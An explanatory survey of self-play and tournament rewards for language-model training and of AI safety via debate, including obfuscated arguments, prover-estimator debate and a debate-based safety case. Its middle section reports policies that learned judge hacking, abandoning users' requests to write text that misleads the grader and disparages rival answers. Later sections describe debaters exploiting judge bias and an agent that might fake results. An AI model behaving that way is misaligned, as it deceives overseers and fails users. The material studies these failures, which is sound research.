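*Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (2024), by Yue Wu, Zhiqing Sun and colleagues, looks for the Nash solution by having a model compete with its own latest version. In each round the current policy $\pi_t$ writes several answers to a prompt, and a preference model estimates how often each answer $y$ would beat the others. The next policy should then satisfy

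$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_t(y)\, \exp\big(\eta\, P(y \succ \pi_t)\big),$$

where $\eta$ controls the size of the step. With $\eta = 2$, an answer that wins 75 percent of its comparisons becomes $e^{0.5} \approx 1.65$ times more likely relative to one that wins half. As with self-play in games, the theory covers the average of all the policies, so the latest one may still go round in circles.

A related method, direct Nash optimization, did poorly in tests by Zhao and colleagues. The trained model scored slightly below the untrained one on one of two benchmarks. But this is weak evidence against the method, because they had to write their own version of it, and that version always used the same outside model as its opponent.

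The game takes the judge's preferences as given, regardless of the algorithm. In the earlier example, where style outweighed quality, the worse output won 73 percent of comparisons. If those are the only two outputs, the Nash solution is to produce the worse one every time.

### Tournaments as a source of reward

Several groups now base the reward on tournaments between a model's own answers. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *ArenaRL* that scoring each answer separately fails once a model becomes good. Its answers to a prompt grow so similar that a judge might score them all between 0.8 and 0.9. Random variation in the scores is then about as large as the differences between answers. GRPO magnifies this noise because it divides by the standard deviation of the scores.

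ArenaRL replaces the scores with a knockout tournament:

1. The policy writes 16 answers to a prompt. It writes one of them, the anchor, by always choosing the most probable next token, and the rest with some randomness.
2. A judge compares the anchor with each of the other 15, in both orders to offset any preference for the first or second position. The results give every answer a provisional rank, or seed.
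3. The answers play a knockout in which the highest seed meets the lowest, so that strong answers are less likely to eliminate each other early.
4. An answer's final rank, from 0 for the best to $N-1$ for the worst of $N$ answers, becomes the reward $1 - \text{rank}/(N-1)$. Training then proceeds as in GRPO.

The two stages need 30 pairings, while comparing every pair would take 120. Using fewer pairings seems to lose little accuracy. In a test with groups of eight, Zhang and colleagues measured how often trained models beat reference answers on travel planning. Models trained with the seeded knockout won 32.5 percent of the time, compared with 32.9 percent for models trained with every pair compared. The rate was 30.2 percent after training with a randomly seeded double-elimination tournament and 16.4 percent before reinforcement learning.

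With groups of 16, the knockout raised this figure to 41.8 percent, while GRPO with separate scores stayed at 16.4 percent. On research reports, counting only valid answers, ArenaRL reached 64.3 percent and GRPO 25.2 percent, but GRPO produced valid answers on only 17 percent of tasks. Some of ArenaRL's advantage may come from its judge rather than the tournament, because that judge read each answer's reasoning and tool use, while GRPO's judge graded only the final answer.

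Rewarding ranks also has a drawback that these results don't measure. Four ranked answers always receive advantages of about 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, even if all four are equally good or the judge is guessing. When the judge can't tell the answers apart, the training signal is therefore only noise, rather than zero.

In *Tournament-GRPO*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) repeat a simpler tournament several times. They shuffle eight answers into small groups, and a judge picks each group's winners using a list of criteria specific to the prompt. Winners get a point and advance to the next round. At the end, the answer with the most points across all repetitions gets a reward of 1, the one with the fewest gets 0, and the others fall in between. With groups of two, each tournament takes seven verdicts, so three repetitions take 21, compared with 28 for judging every pair.

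The model wrote research reports, which a judge scored out of 100. After the second pass through the training data, the best tournament setting scored 55.1, while comparing every pair scored 50.6 and the best method based on separate scores reached 50.7. But Yang and colleagues trained only once with each of ten tournament settings, and the results varied erratically. In tournaments of pairs, the score with three repetitions fell from 52.3 after the first pass to 47.8 after the second, while the score with four rose from 46.3 to 55.0. The average over all ten settings after the second pass was 51.8, only about one point above the best method based on separate scores.

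The judge in these evaluations had also supplied the rewards, so Yang and colleagues had a different model grade several versions from the end of the first pass. The best tournament version scored 43.1, compared with 35.5 for the version trained by comparing every pair and 33.5 for the best version trained by scoring each output separately. On a separate medical benchmark, the best setting beat comparing every pair by less than one point.

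### Tournaments where a verifier ties

In *Reasoning Arena*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) use comparisons only where a mechanical check provides no signal. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics and science problems, with eight attempts at each problem. When some attempts are right and others wrong, the mechanical check supplies the reward as usual. When all eight are right or all are wrong, a judge compares their reasoning. Among correct attempts, the judge tended to penalize gaps in the argument. Among incorrect ones, it preferred an organized attempt, such as working out small cases to find a pattern, to an unsupported guess.

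To save time, the system starts the tournament before all the attempts are finished. It compares each new attempt with the current best, worst and middle ones, so eight attempts need at most 18 comparisons instead of the 28 it would take to compare every pair. A Bradley–Terry model then converts the incomplete results into rewards.

Zhou and colleagues tested the trained models on problems with known answers and on programming tasks with test suites, so no judge's taste affected the scores.

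| Source of the reward | Average score |
|---|---|
| Verifier only | 46.3 |
| Judge only, separate scores | 47.3 |
| Judge only, tournaments | 51.6 |
| Verifier, with separate scores for ties | 51.3 |
| Verifier, with full tournaments for ties | 53.5 |
| Verifier, with the faster tournaments for ties | 53.9 |

This is the best evidence that comparisons can improve a training signal, and it separates the effect of comparing from the effect of having a judge at all. Adding separate scores for tied groups improved the average by 5.0 points, and replacing those scores with full tournaments added another 2.2. So most of the improvement came from breaking the ties, which didn't require comparisons. Comparisons mattered more when the judge worked without a verifier, raising the average by 4.3 points.

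The main judge was DeepSeekMath-V2, the learned grader for proofs, which has 685 billion parameters. It was far more capable than the model it was used to train, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a model becomes more capable than its judge.

### Changing the opponent or the judge

A tournament between a model's own answers always provides evenly matched opponents. Zhao and colleagues instead choose opponents from a pool of three other models. The policy and its opponents have Elo ratings, $R(\pi)$ and $R(M)$, and the chance of meeting opponent $M$ is proportional to

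$$\exp\left(-\frac{|R(\pi) - R(M)|}{T}\right).$$

The policy starts with a rating of 1,350, and the opponents start at 1,400, 1,700 and 2,000. With $T = 200$, the first opponent chosen is the weakest about 79 percent of the time and the strongest about 4 percent. As the policy's rating rises, it meets stronger opponents more often. The opponents write their answers in advance, so they don't react to the policy, and the contest still consists of judging answers in pairs.

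On AlpacaEval, a benchmark that compares models' answers with those of a fixed model, the policy's win rate rose from 33.4 to 51.2 percent. The benchmark's adjustment for length removed about three-quarters of that gain, leaving a rise from 33.6 to 38.0 percent, even though training gave no reward to answers more than 300 words longer than the opponent's. A model trained on separate scores reached 37.4 percent on the adjusted measure, close to the 38.0 percent from training against adaptive opponents, but its training scores came from a different grader. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation, the policy ended with the same score it started with.

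It is also unclear whether evenly matched opponents made a difference. Zhao and colleagues trained another policy against a single model with 1.5 billion parameters, about a fifth of the policy's size. On the length-adjusted measure, this policy scored higher than the one trained against adaptive opponents at the first two checkpoints and lower at the third.

In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, one copy of a model, the Challenger, writes prompts and another, the Solver, answers them. A fixed reward model grades each answer. The Solver is trained to raise the average grade and the Challenger to lower it. The model trained this way won 40.6 percent of comparisons with the original, and a model given ordinary training on human-written prompts won 40.9 percent. Continuing with self-play after ordinary training raised the win rate to 43.1 percent.

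An opponent can replace human prompts, but a reward model still grades the answers, and the paper says that its judgment limits how far the method can go. With an earlier reward model, the Solver learned to answer most prompts with Python code, whether or not they called for it. The remedy was to reward both players for the quality of the exchange, as graded by the original model, which meant the game was no longer zero-sum.

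Ou and colleagues train the judge as well. Their model writes four answers to each prompt and compares every pair four times. An answer's reward is its win rate, adjusted for length. The model also earns a reward as a judge when its verdict agrees with the overall ranking. On AlpacaEval, the model's length-adjusted win rate rose from 52.4 to 59.9 percent, but only to 54.5 percent without the reward for judging.

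That reward measures the judge's consistency, not its accuracy. A judge that always prefers the more confident answer will agree perfectly with a ranking based on its own verdicts. J-Zero, which also retrains its judge, avoids this circularity by ranking answers according to how the system produced them.

The methods also differ in who checked the results.

| Method | Judge during training | Main test of the results |
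|---|---|---|
| ArenaRL | Qwen3-Max | Qwen3-Max and Claude 4 Sonnet |
| Tournament-GRPO | Qwen2.5-72B | The same model, with a second model as a check |
| Reasoning Arena | A verifier, and DeepSeekMath-V2 for ties | Known answers and software tests |
| Elo-Evolve | Qwen3-14B | Benchmarks that use other models as judges |
| Language Self-Play | A fixed reward model | GPT-4o |
| SERL | The model itself | GPT-4o and AlpacaEval |

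Only Reasoning Arena's main results are measured against a standard that doesn't depend on a model's opinion. For ArenaRL, Zhang and colleagues also compared the model judges' verdicts with people's and found 73.9 percent agreement. That is reassuring, but the paper doesn't report whether the model judges favoured ArenaRL in the roughly one quarter of cases where they disagreed with people.

### When one judge's mistakes fool another

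Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* that testing a model with a judge that played no part in its training can fail badly. They used a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as their standard of quality and trained smaller judges to imitate its verdicts. Some of these judges gave a score immediately, and others reasoned in writing first. Liu and colleagues then trained policies against the small judges and had the large model grade the results.

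Policies trained against the judges that scored immediately showed ordinary reward hacking. Their scores from the small judge kept rising while those from the large model eventually fell. With the best reasoning judges, both scores rose, which looked like real improvement. But when Liu and colleagues read more than 100 outputs from one of these policies, they found that it no longer attempted what users asked and had learned to write text that misled the judge about the quality of its answers. This form of reward hacking is called judge hacking.

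The same outputs misled GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training, when it compared outputs in pairs on a separate benchmark. The large model still gave high scores after Liu and colleagues rewrote its instructions to warn it about the tactic. The effect isn't automatic, since policies that started from two other models scored much lower on the separate benchmark.

Switching to comparisons during training did not help. Liu and colleagues trained a reasoning judge to compare answers, and it agreed with the large model on 94.8 percent of ordinary pairs. They rewarded each output of an 8-billion-parameter policy by its win rate against the policy's other outputs. On the outside benchmark, the policy scored 86.2 percent on difficult prompts by misleading the judge, almost level with OpenAI's far more capable o3 at 86.8. Some of its outputs could also make the rival answer look worse. Lazear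 described this problem in 1989 among workers whose pay depends on rank, who can gain as much by sabotaging a colleague as by doing better work.

A judge's high accuracy on ordinary answers is little protection once a policy has trained against it, because training pushes the policy toward the unusual answers that the judge gets wrong. Agreement between two judges is also weaker evidence than it appears, since both can have the same weakness. This doesn't show that ArenaRL or Tournament-GRPO produced misleading outputs, but a second model's approval can't rule that out. Liu and colleagues discovered the problem by reading the outputs, which worked because people could judge the tasks for themselves.

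## Why AI safety via debate uses two opposing debaters

A judge who compares two answers sees only what their writers put into them. If the flaw in the worse answer is well hidden, the better answer may not reveal it, and training will reward hiding flaws. Debate gives a second AI system a reason to find the flaw and show it to the judge. Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way to train systems that are more capable than the people supervising them.

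### The rules of the game

The basic game has five steps.

1. Two AI debaters, usually called Alice and Bob, see a question.
2. Each gives an answer. They may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A person reads the debate and decides which debater said the most useful true thing.
5. The game is zero-sum, and training makes each debater better at winning.

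One model can play both sides, as in AlphaZero's self-play, which keeps the debaters equally strong. After training, users can take the answer from step 2 without running the rest of the debate. The hope is that a model trained to expect a challenge will give an answer it can defend.

Suppose the question is where to go on vacation. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which the judge prefers because it is warmer. Alice then points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate stops when one side doesn't expect another statement to change the judge's mind. If Alice switches to Hawaii halfway through, she should lose, because she has conceded that Bali was a good enough reply to Alaska. This rule keeps the debate on a single line of argument.

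The proposal depends on the claim that, in this game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If that is true, both debaters do best by telling the truth as convincingly as they can. Irving and colleagues say it is an empirical question whether the claim holds in a particular setting.

The game differs from a trial or a school debate in two ways. Debaters are not assigned positions, so none is rewarded specifically for arguing something false. And a debater can win by refuting just one of the opponent's points, even if the others are sound. Judges may find this rule unnatural, since a moving argument can stay persuasive after a lesser one has been refuted. But without it the debaters would have to go through every point, and debates on difficult questions could not be short.

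In AI safety via debate, the two debaters have opposed rewards, so each gains by exposing the other's false statements. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both are honest, which might seem safer, but rejected this because nobody has a definition of honesty that a training program could measure. Two debaters with a shared reward could agree on false statements that are consistent with each other.

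### What the judge sees

"AI safety via debate" uses Go as its model. A novice who sees a move by AlphaZero can't tell whether it is good. But a second copy of AlphaZero can show the best reply, the first copy can answer that, and so on until the game ends, when the novice only has to count the score. The quality of the first move depends on every possible continuation, and there are far too many to examine. One game shows only one continuation, but it is evidence about the others because a strong player who saw a better one would have chosen it.

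The same reasoning explains why a judge can learn more from a debate than from comparing finished answers. Suppose a report contains 1,000 steps, one of them is wrong, and the judge has time to check ten. The judge will find the error 1 percent of the time by choosing steps at random. A rival report doesn't improve those odds. But an opponent who knows where the error is can point to it, and then the judge has to check only one step.

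*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from programming. One AI system writes a large change to some software and another reviews it. The reviewer says a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The coder traces the function step by step to show the value is right. The reviewer then disputes one step, a call to a software library, and the coder cites the library's documentation. The reviewer replies that the documentation is for a different version from the one in use. A person can check the version number in seconds without reading the rest of the code.

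The opponent changes the evidence the judge sees, which is a stronger reason for using one than the arithmetic of relative rewards. But this benefit depends on the opponent being able to find the flaw and the judge deciding the last disputed point correctly, a condition that is easy to miss in the Go example.

### From P to PSPACE

Irving and colleagues made the idea precise by replacing the human judge with a fast computer program $H$, which reads a question $q$ and the debaters' statements and outputs yes or no. The debaters have unlimited computing power. In the formulas below, ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for all".

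| Who speaks | The answer is yes if | Problems this can solve |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $H(q)$ | P |
| Alice | $\exists x\; H(q,x)$ | NP |
| Alice, then Bob | $\exists x\, \forall y\; H(q,x,y)$ | $\Sigma_2$P |
| Alice and Bob in turn, many times | $\exists x_0\, \forall x_1\, \exists x_2 \cdots H(q,x_0,x_1,x_2,\dots)$ | PSPACE |

In the second row, Alice's statement $x$ is the certificate that the judge checks. In the third row, Alice has to find a statement that holds up against every possible reply. Bob searches the replies and shows the judge only the best one, because if that one fails, the others would too.

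Chess problems have the same form. "White can force checkmate in two moves" means that there is a move for White such that, for every reply by Black, there is a second move that gives mate. Longer games need more alternations. If the number of turns can grow as a fixed power of the question's length, debate can settle every problem in PSPACE. These are the problems a computer can solve with memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, however long the computation takes. A computation with only 100 bits of memory can pass through $2^{100}$ states, about $10^{30}$, so it may run far too long for anyone to follow, but a fast judge can still settle its result by watching one perfectly played debate.

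Irving and colleagues present the comparison to complexity theory as an analogy and don't expect real models to solve every problem in PSPACE. The theorem shows that debate can settle questions the judge couldn't answer alone, provided that the debaters play perfectly and the judge makes no mistakes.

### A debate about prime numbers

"AI safety via debate" uses counting primes as an example, and a small case shows how the debate narrows down where a false claim goes wrong. There are 11 primes up to 32. Suppose Alice says there are 12. The rules require her to split the range in half and say how many primes are in each half, with the two counts adding up to her total. Since the total is false, at least one of the counts must be false too. Bob picks a false one, and Alice has to split that half in the same way.

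| Range in dispute | Alice's count | Alice's split | True split | Bob picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–32 | 12 | 6 + 6 | 6 + 5 | 17–32 |
| 17–32 | 6 | 3 + 3 | 3 + 2 | 25–32 |
| 25–32 | 3 | 1 + 2 | 0 + 2 | 25–28 |
| 25–28 | 1 | 1 + 0 | 0 + 0 | 25–26 |
| 25–26 | 1 | 1 + 0 | 0 + 0 | 25 |

After five choices, Alice has to defend the claim that 25 is prime. The judge knows that 25 is 5 × 5, so Bob wins. If Alice had said 11 and split every range correctly, Bob would have had no half with a false claim to pick.

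The judge only did a few additions and checked one number. Doubling the range adds one round, so a dispute about the primes up to a billion takes about 30 rounds. But Bob had to know which half was false each time. If he had guessed, his chance of being right five times in a row would have been 1 in 32, and over 30 rounds it would be about 1 in a billion. The theorem assumes Bob can count the primes in any range.

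### Debating about pixels

Irving and colleagues first tested debate on MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. The debaters saw the whole image and the judge saw only a few pixels. Giving the debaters extra information was a substitute for making them more intelligent than the judge.

The judge was a small neural network trained to recognize digits from four or six randomly chosen pixels of the pen stroke. In each debate, an honest player claimed the true digit and a liar claimed another. They took turns choosing pixels to reveal, which they could not fake, and the judge then decided which claimed digit was more likely. Both players used a search program rather than a trained model. The program tried 10,000 continuations before each move and could consult the judge freely, so the players played close to perfectly.

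| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Honest player's wins if the lie can change | Honest player's wins if the lie is fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

When the liar had to commit to a wrong digit in advance, the players held a separate debate for each of the nine wrong digits. The honest player had to win all nine for the image to count as correct, so the percentages can be compared with the judge's accuracy on its own. Without this commitment, the liar won if the judge believed any wrong digit. The liar could start by making a 5 look like a 3, then switch to an 8 if the honest player's pixels ruled out the 3. Commitment also matters in the prime-counting debate, where Alice would never lose if the earlier counts could change.

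Lying players found it especially easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. The rules let players reveal only pixels in the pen stroke, so the honest player could not present the decisive evidence that a spot where an 8 would have ink was blank.

The experiment compared debate only with randomly chosen pixels, so its results don't show how much of the improvement came from having an opponent and how much came from letting a well-informed player choose the evidence. An honest player choosing all six pixels might have done even better than debate, though a liar choosing all six would presumably have greatly reduced the judge's accuracy.

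Irving and colleagues also tried a version with people. The debaters saw a photograph of a cat or a dog and could reveal only one pixel to the judge. In one example, Alice says a small rectangle is centered on the cat's green eye. Bob, who is lying, says the photograph shows a dog on a lawn and the green is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Each lie has to fit more facts than the last, until the dispute is about one pixel. Irving and colleagues found it extremely hard to lie, but the games were informal and they reported no counts.

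### Worries about the judge

Irving and colleagues worried first that human judges may believe whatever they already want to. Psychologists call this belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion seems right. If one debater opens with a falsehood that the judge already accepts, the other's refutation may rest on premises that both debaters know to be true but the judge rejects. The theory implies that once judges are good enough, only the debaters' ability limits the result, but nobody knows whether people are good enough. Developers could have several judges vote, or select and train people who judge well, but skilled debaters would learn to exploit any remaining bias.

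The judge may not understand the point that the debaters end up disputing. Suppose the debate is about a proof thousands of pages long in a field the judge has never studied. One debater says where the first mistake is, and the two sides narrow the dispute to a single inference full of unfamiliar terms. The judge might still be able to check its logical form, as anyone can see that "all A are B, and this is an A" implies "this is a B". Irving and colleagues expected this example to leave readers uneasy. Some reasoning can't be reduced to logical form, and a judge who has never learned to combine several pieces of weak evidence may not recognize when a debater has done it properly.

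Training systems to be as convincing as possible also resembles training them to deceive. Even if honesty wins at first, debaters that have all become honest could forget how to expose lies and then lose to the first one that starts lying again. Irving and colleagues wanted judges to reward a debater who admits that a question is too hard and successfully defends that admission. A successful lie could be disastrous, while a debate that ends with an honest "I don't know" does little harm.

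A debate that is too short can fail even if the judge is perfect and every statement is true. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, studied a model in which debaters take turns revealing true facts and the judge draws the right conclusion from them. If each debater can reveal $N$ facts and the answer depends on at most $N$, the truth wins, because either side can reveal everything relevant. If the answer depends on more facts, the result can be badly wrong. Suppose a light is on only if exactly one of two switches is up, each switch is equally likely to be up or down, and each debater may reveal one fact. The honest debater reveals the position of one switch, which leaves the chance that the light is on at 50 percent. The opponent then reveals an irrelevant fact, so the judge still has no idea whether the light is on.

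### Flaws that neither debater can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes later debates between people about physics problems, in which one person argued for the right answer and another for a wrong one. The dishonest debaters found many tricks, and the researchers changed the rules to block them. For example, they introduced cross-examination to stop debaters from later changing the meaning of an ambiguous statement. With AI debaters, this means saving a copy of the debater when it makes the statement and letting the opponent question the copy. The copy has no access to the rest of the debate, so it can't adjust its answers to fit.

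Researchers found no fix for one trick in debate, which they called the obfuscated argument. The dishonest debater builds a long argument with a fatal error somewhere, and neither side knows where the error is. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is false but can't win by pointing to a particular step.

Their simplest example is the number RSA-2048, which has 617 digits. A quick test shows that it isn't prime without revealing its factors, and it is too large for anyone to factor in practice. Suppose Alice claims that it is prime because it has no factor below some number $X$ and none above it. Bob knows that one of these two claims must be false, but not which. If he guesses, Alice can split the chosen range again, and finding a factor this way would take about 1,000 correct guesses in a row. Bob won the debate about primes up to 32 because he knew where the lie was. Here both debaters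 know that Alice's argument contains a lie, but neither can find it, so Bob can't expose it.

If the judge rejects a long argument because of a general doubt, honest arguments lose, since a dishonest Bob can say of any good argument that it must contain an error somewhere. But if the judge accepts long arguments until someone finds the flaw, obfuscated ones win. The judge can't easily tell the two cases apart by checking steps, because every step checked in an honest argument is correct, and so is almost every step in a dishonest one.

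Barnes and Christiano didn't think RSA-2048 would fool a careful judge, who could learn that factoring is notoriously hard. They were more worried that the trick worked in ordinary physics, where they believed they could build such arguments for every question they had studied. A debater starts with the answer they have to defend and looks for a related claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues that the claim is true and supports the answer, then defends the claim in the same way. After enough repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to prove almost anything.

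Honest arguments can be just as unwieldy. Barnes and Christiano wrote out two that had about 30 claims each and were less than half finished. The judge would often have had to be at least 99 percent sure of a single claim to side with the honest debater. If an argument needs 60 independent claims and the judge is 99 percent sure of each, the chance that all of them are true is about 55 percent.

Their evidence consists of worked examples, with no measured success rate, but their theoretical conclusion would greatly limit what debate can do. They had hoped that clever debaters could settle a huge argument by exploring a small part of it. They concluded that when debaters have limited computing power, we can trust only arguments that are small enough to check in full or that still hold despite a few errors. In complexity terms, this reduces debate from PSPACE to MA, a class like NP except that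 the checker may use random numbers. Many things that experts know would fall outside MA, because an expert's confidence often comes from experience that doesn't break down into steps a layperson could follow.

### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes a debate designed for a judge who can check only a small part of an argument. One debater, Alice, writes out the complete argument in steps small enough for a person to check. The other, Bob, either accepts it or points to one step. The judge looks only at that step, and Bob wins if it is wrong.

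Obfuscation fails in this protocol because the argument has to be finite and visible. To argue that RSA-2048 is prime, Alice would have to show a failed division for every possible factor, which would take more than $10^{300}$ lines. When an argument is short enough to write out, Bob can find an error by checking each line. The protocol is "doubly efficient" because the honest debater needs little more computation than solving the problem takes, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and the judge needs far less.

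The paper also explains why the theory needs a second debater. Classical results show how a fast judge can check a single untrusted prover on any problem in PSPACE, but those methods use the exact code of the computation, and nobody has the code for human judgment. The results no longer hold when the computation consults an oracle, a source of answers that can be queried but not inspected, but competing provers can overcome this limitation.

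Real judges disagree, so the protocol also has a version in which debaters estimate probabilities. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps students learn, and Alice reviews the existing studies. At each step that calls for judgment, Alice estimates how people would decide. For example, Alice might exclude a study and say that three-quarters of people would find a clear flaw in its methods. If Bob objects, the question goes to a group of human raters, and Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to three-quarters.

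When the argument involves chance, each debater supplies a random number and the protocol combines them, so neither side can control the result. This addresses another concern raised in 2018, that in a simulation with random noise, a dishonest debater could choose noise that looked plausible at every step but added up to a highly improbable outcome.

The guarantee depends on how sensitive the conclusion is to small errors in the human verdicts. If the probability of each human verdict shifts by up to 1 percentage point, the probability of the final answer may shift by up to $K$ points. The number of human judgments the protocol needs grows with $K^2$, so an argument with $K = 20$ needs about 100 times as many as one with $K = 2$. For an argument with 10,000 steps, the protocol loses its advantage over checking every step once $K$ reaches roughly 100.

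### How little the judge has to read

Having one debater write out a computation and the other point to an error also makes the judge's task remarkably short. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, count how many bits of a debate a judge has to look at. They describe the computation as a circuit, a network of simple logic gates that each combine two bits into one. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. For a circuit with $s$ gates, the judge reads the gate's number, which takes $\log_2 s$ bits, and then three more bits for the gate's output and its two inputs:

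$$\text{bits read} \le \log_2 s + 3.$$

The judge needs to read 23 bits for a circuit with a million gates and 43 for one with a trillion. The same method works on the judge's own reasoning, because Alice can write out what the judge would have computed after a long debate and Bob can challenge one step of it. So debate with a fast judge can solve the same problems as debate with a judge who reads a number of bits that grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. Both versions allow the judge a modest amount of fixed advice for each question length. The judge can't read many fewer bits than this, because any answer that depends on all of a million bits requires reading at least 20.

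The theorem measures how many bits the judge must read, but not how hard they are to understand. It also again assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, so it doesn't solve the problem of obfuscated arguments. If Bob can't find the faulty gate, the judge's ability to check it by reading 23 bits doesn't help.

### Letting Bob be uncertain

If everything is written out, the debaters can no longer go straight to the disputed point, which was the main attraction of debate. Prover-estimator debate, from the 2025 paper that described the code review, is meant to keep that advantage and still defeat obfuscation, and it no longer requires Bob to find the flaw.

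1. Alice answers the question, and Bob estimates the probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether that estimate is too high, too low or about right, and then splits the claim into a few subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. Alice gains if these new estimates imply that Bob's earlier one was wrong in the direction Alice named, and loses if they imply the opposite.
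5. Alice picks one subclaim, and the process repeats from step 2 with Bob's estimate for that subclaim.
6. In the last round, a human verdict replaces Bob's new estimates.

Alice's reward is $a(z - \hat p)$, multiplied by a factor that increases each round. Here $\hat p$ is Bob's earlier estimate, $a$ is 1 if Alice says the estimate is too low and −1 if she says it is too high, and $z$ is 1 if the claim turns out to be true and 0 otherwise. Bob loses whatever Alice gains.

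Suppose Alice argues that RSA-2048 is prime by dividing the possible factors into ten ranges and claiming that none contains a factor. Bob knows that exactly one range contains the smaller factor, but not which one. If all ten are equally likely, each of Alice's subclaims has a 90 percent chance of being true. These estimates are consistent with Bob's initial claim that the number is certainly not prime, so Alice can't catch Bob in a contradiction. If Alice picks a range at random and says 90 percent is too low, Alice gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, for an average of zero. To gain on average, Alice would have to know more than Bob about where the factor is.

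By the main theorem, Bob can always find estimates that Alice can't profitably dispute, on average over the questions, without using much more computation than Alice. How much more depends on the number of subclaims in each split, $q$, because Bob's computation includes a factor of $2^{3q}$, which is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten.

But a dishonest Bob can abuse the same freedom. If all ten subclaims and the conclusion are true, Bob can still say that exactly one subclaim is false, which would make the conclusion certainly false, while giving each subclaim a 90 percent chance of being true. He is then completely wrong about the conclusion but off by only 10 percentage points on each subclaim, so an honest Alice can't recover much by challenging any one of them.

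Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee a win only for honest arguments that are stable. An argument has stability $\rho$ if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability $\epsilon$ of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability $\rho\epsilon$ of being wrong. An argument that needs each of its ten subclaims to be true has $\rho = 10$. More stable arguments have lower values. Suppose a drug counts as effective if most studies support it, and two-thirds of them do. The conclusion is overturned only if at least a quarter of the supporting studies are wrong. The probability of that is at most $4\epsilon$, so $\rho = 4$ however many studies there are.

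If an argument doesn't meet this stability requirement, the protocol may reject a true conclusion, but an honest Bob can still defeat false ones. Mathematical proofs are the worst case because one wrong step invalidates them, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving them to a proof checker such as Lean.

The rewards can be small. An honest Alice with a stable argument can expect to earn at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$, where $d$ is the number of levels of subclaims. With $\rho = 4$ and three levels, that is 1/256, so training would need many debates to distinguish honest from dishonest play. The guarantee also holds only if Alice settles on a strategy first and Bob then adapts to it. The first version of the main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability, and a July 2026 revision corrects it.

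### Checking subclaims at random

Three of the researchers who found that error helped design a simpler protocol. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), Alice splits a claim into subclaims and says which ones are true. Alice loses at once if Bob shows that the conclusion is too sensitive to the subclaims. Otherwise, Bob chooses a subclaim at random, using probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

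Suppose one debater, Alice, says that two-thirds of published studies support a claim that most of them actually contradict. She must be lying about at least a quarter of the studies she counts as support, so if her opponent, Bob, picks one of these supporting studies at random, he has at least a 1 in 4 chance of catching a lie. If Alice instead says that 50 of 99 studies support the claim, Bob wins by pointing out that a single error would reverse the majority.

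With $d$ levels, Bob catches a false claim with probability at least $1/\rho^d$. For $\rho = 4$ and three levels, that is 1 in 64, and after 300 debates the chance of missing the lie every time is below 1 percent. The guarantee holds for each question, whereas the earlier protocol's held only on average. Honesty is the best strategy for both sides, whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also prove a matching limit, that no protocol can check such arguments with substantially fewer than $\rho^d$ queries if the debaters can access human judgment only by querying it.

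This result weakens the case for an opponent. Bob doesn't have to outthink Alice or know which subclaims are false. Both his moves follow a formula, so a trusted program could make them. The limit holds even when Bob is entirely honest and helps the judge. For stable arguments, then, random inspection does much of what a brilliant opponent was originally needed for in the theory. A trained opponent would still be valuable when it knows where the flaw is, because it could go straight to it and save hundreds of debates.

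### A safety case built on debate

All these theorems describe what happens when the debaters play well and the judge gets the last step right. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what developers would have to show before they could rely on that. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. The setting here is an AI company that uses an AI agent for research and fears that it might fake results. The agent works in an offline data center for about 12 hours, doing a week or two of human work, and returns a paper. The developers then reset the data center. Their argument has four main claims:

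1. Training has brought the debaters close to the best possible play.
2. When they play that well, the agent gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. Further training during use keeps the error rate low.
4. In this setting, so few errors can't cause a disaster.

Buhl and colleagues argue that a debate can be trusted if two claims hold. The first is that a process too large to carry out, which writes out every argument and counterargument and asks a judge about every path through them, would reach the truth. The second is that a single debate gives the same result as that process. The debate theorems mainly support the second claim. A protocol that prevents obfuscation supports it as long as the argument is stable, but Buhl and colleagues had no evidence yet that arguments about typical research questions are stable.

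Whether the full process would reach the truth depends on the judges. If they make systematic mistakes, the debaters will learn to exploit them. In practice, a model would imitate human judges to save time, which could add further bias. Buhl and colleagues also describe a loophole in prover-estimator debate. Alice could define a word differently from one subclaim to the next, so that each subclaim is true but together they seem to prove something false. A judge who sees only the last subclaim wouldn't notice. Cross-examination can catch this, but nobody has yet combined it with the prover-estimator protocol.

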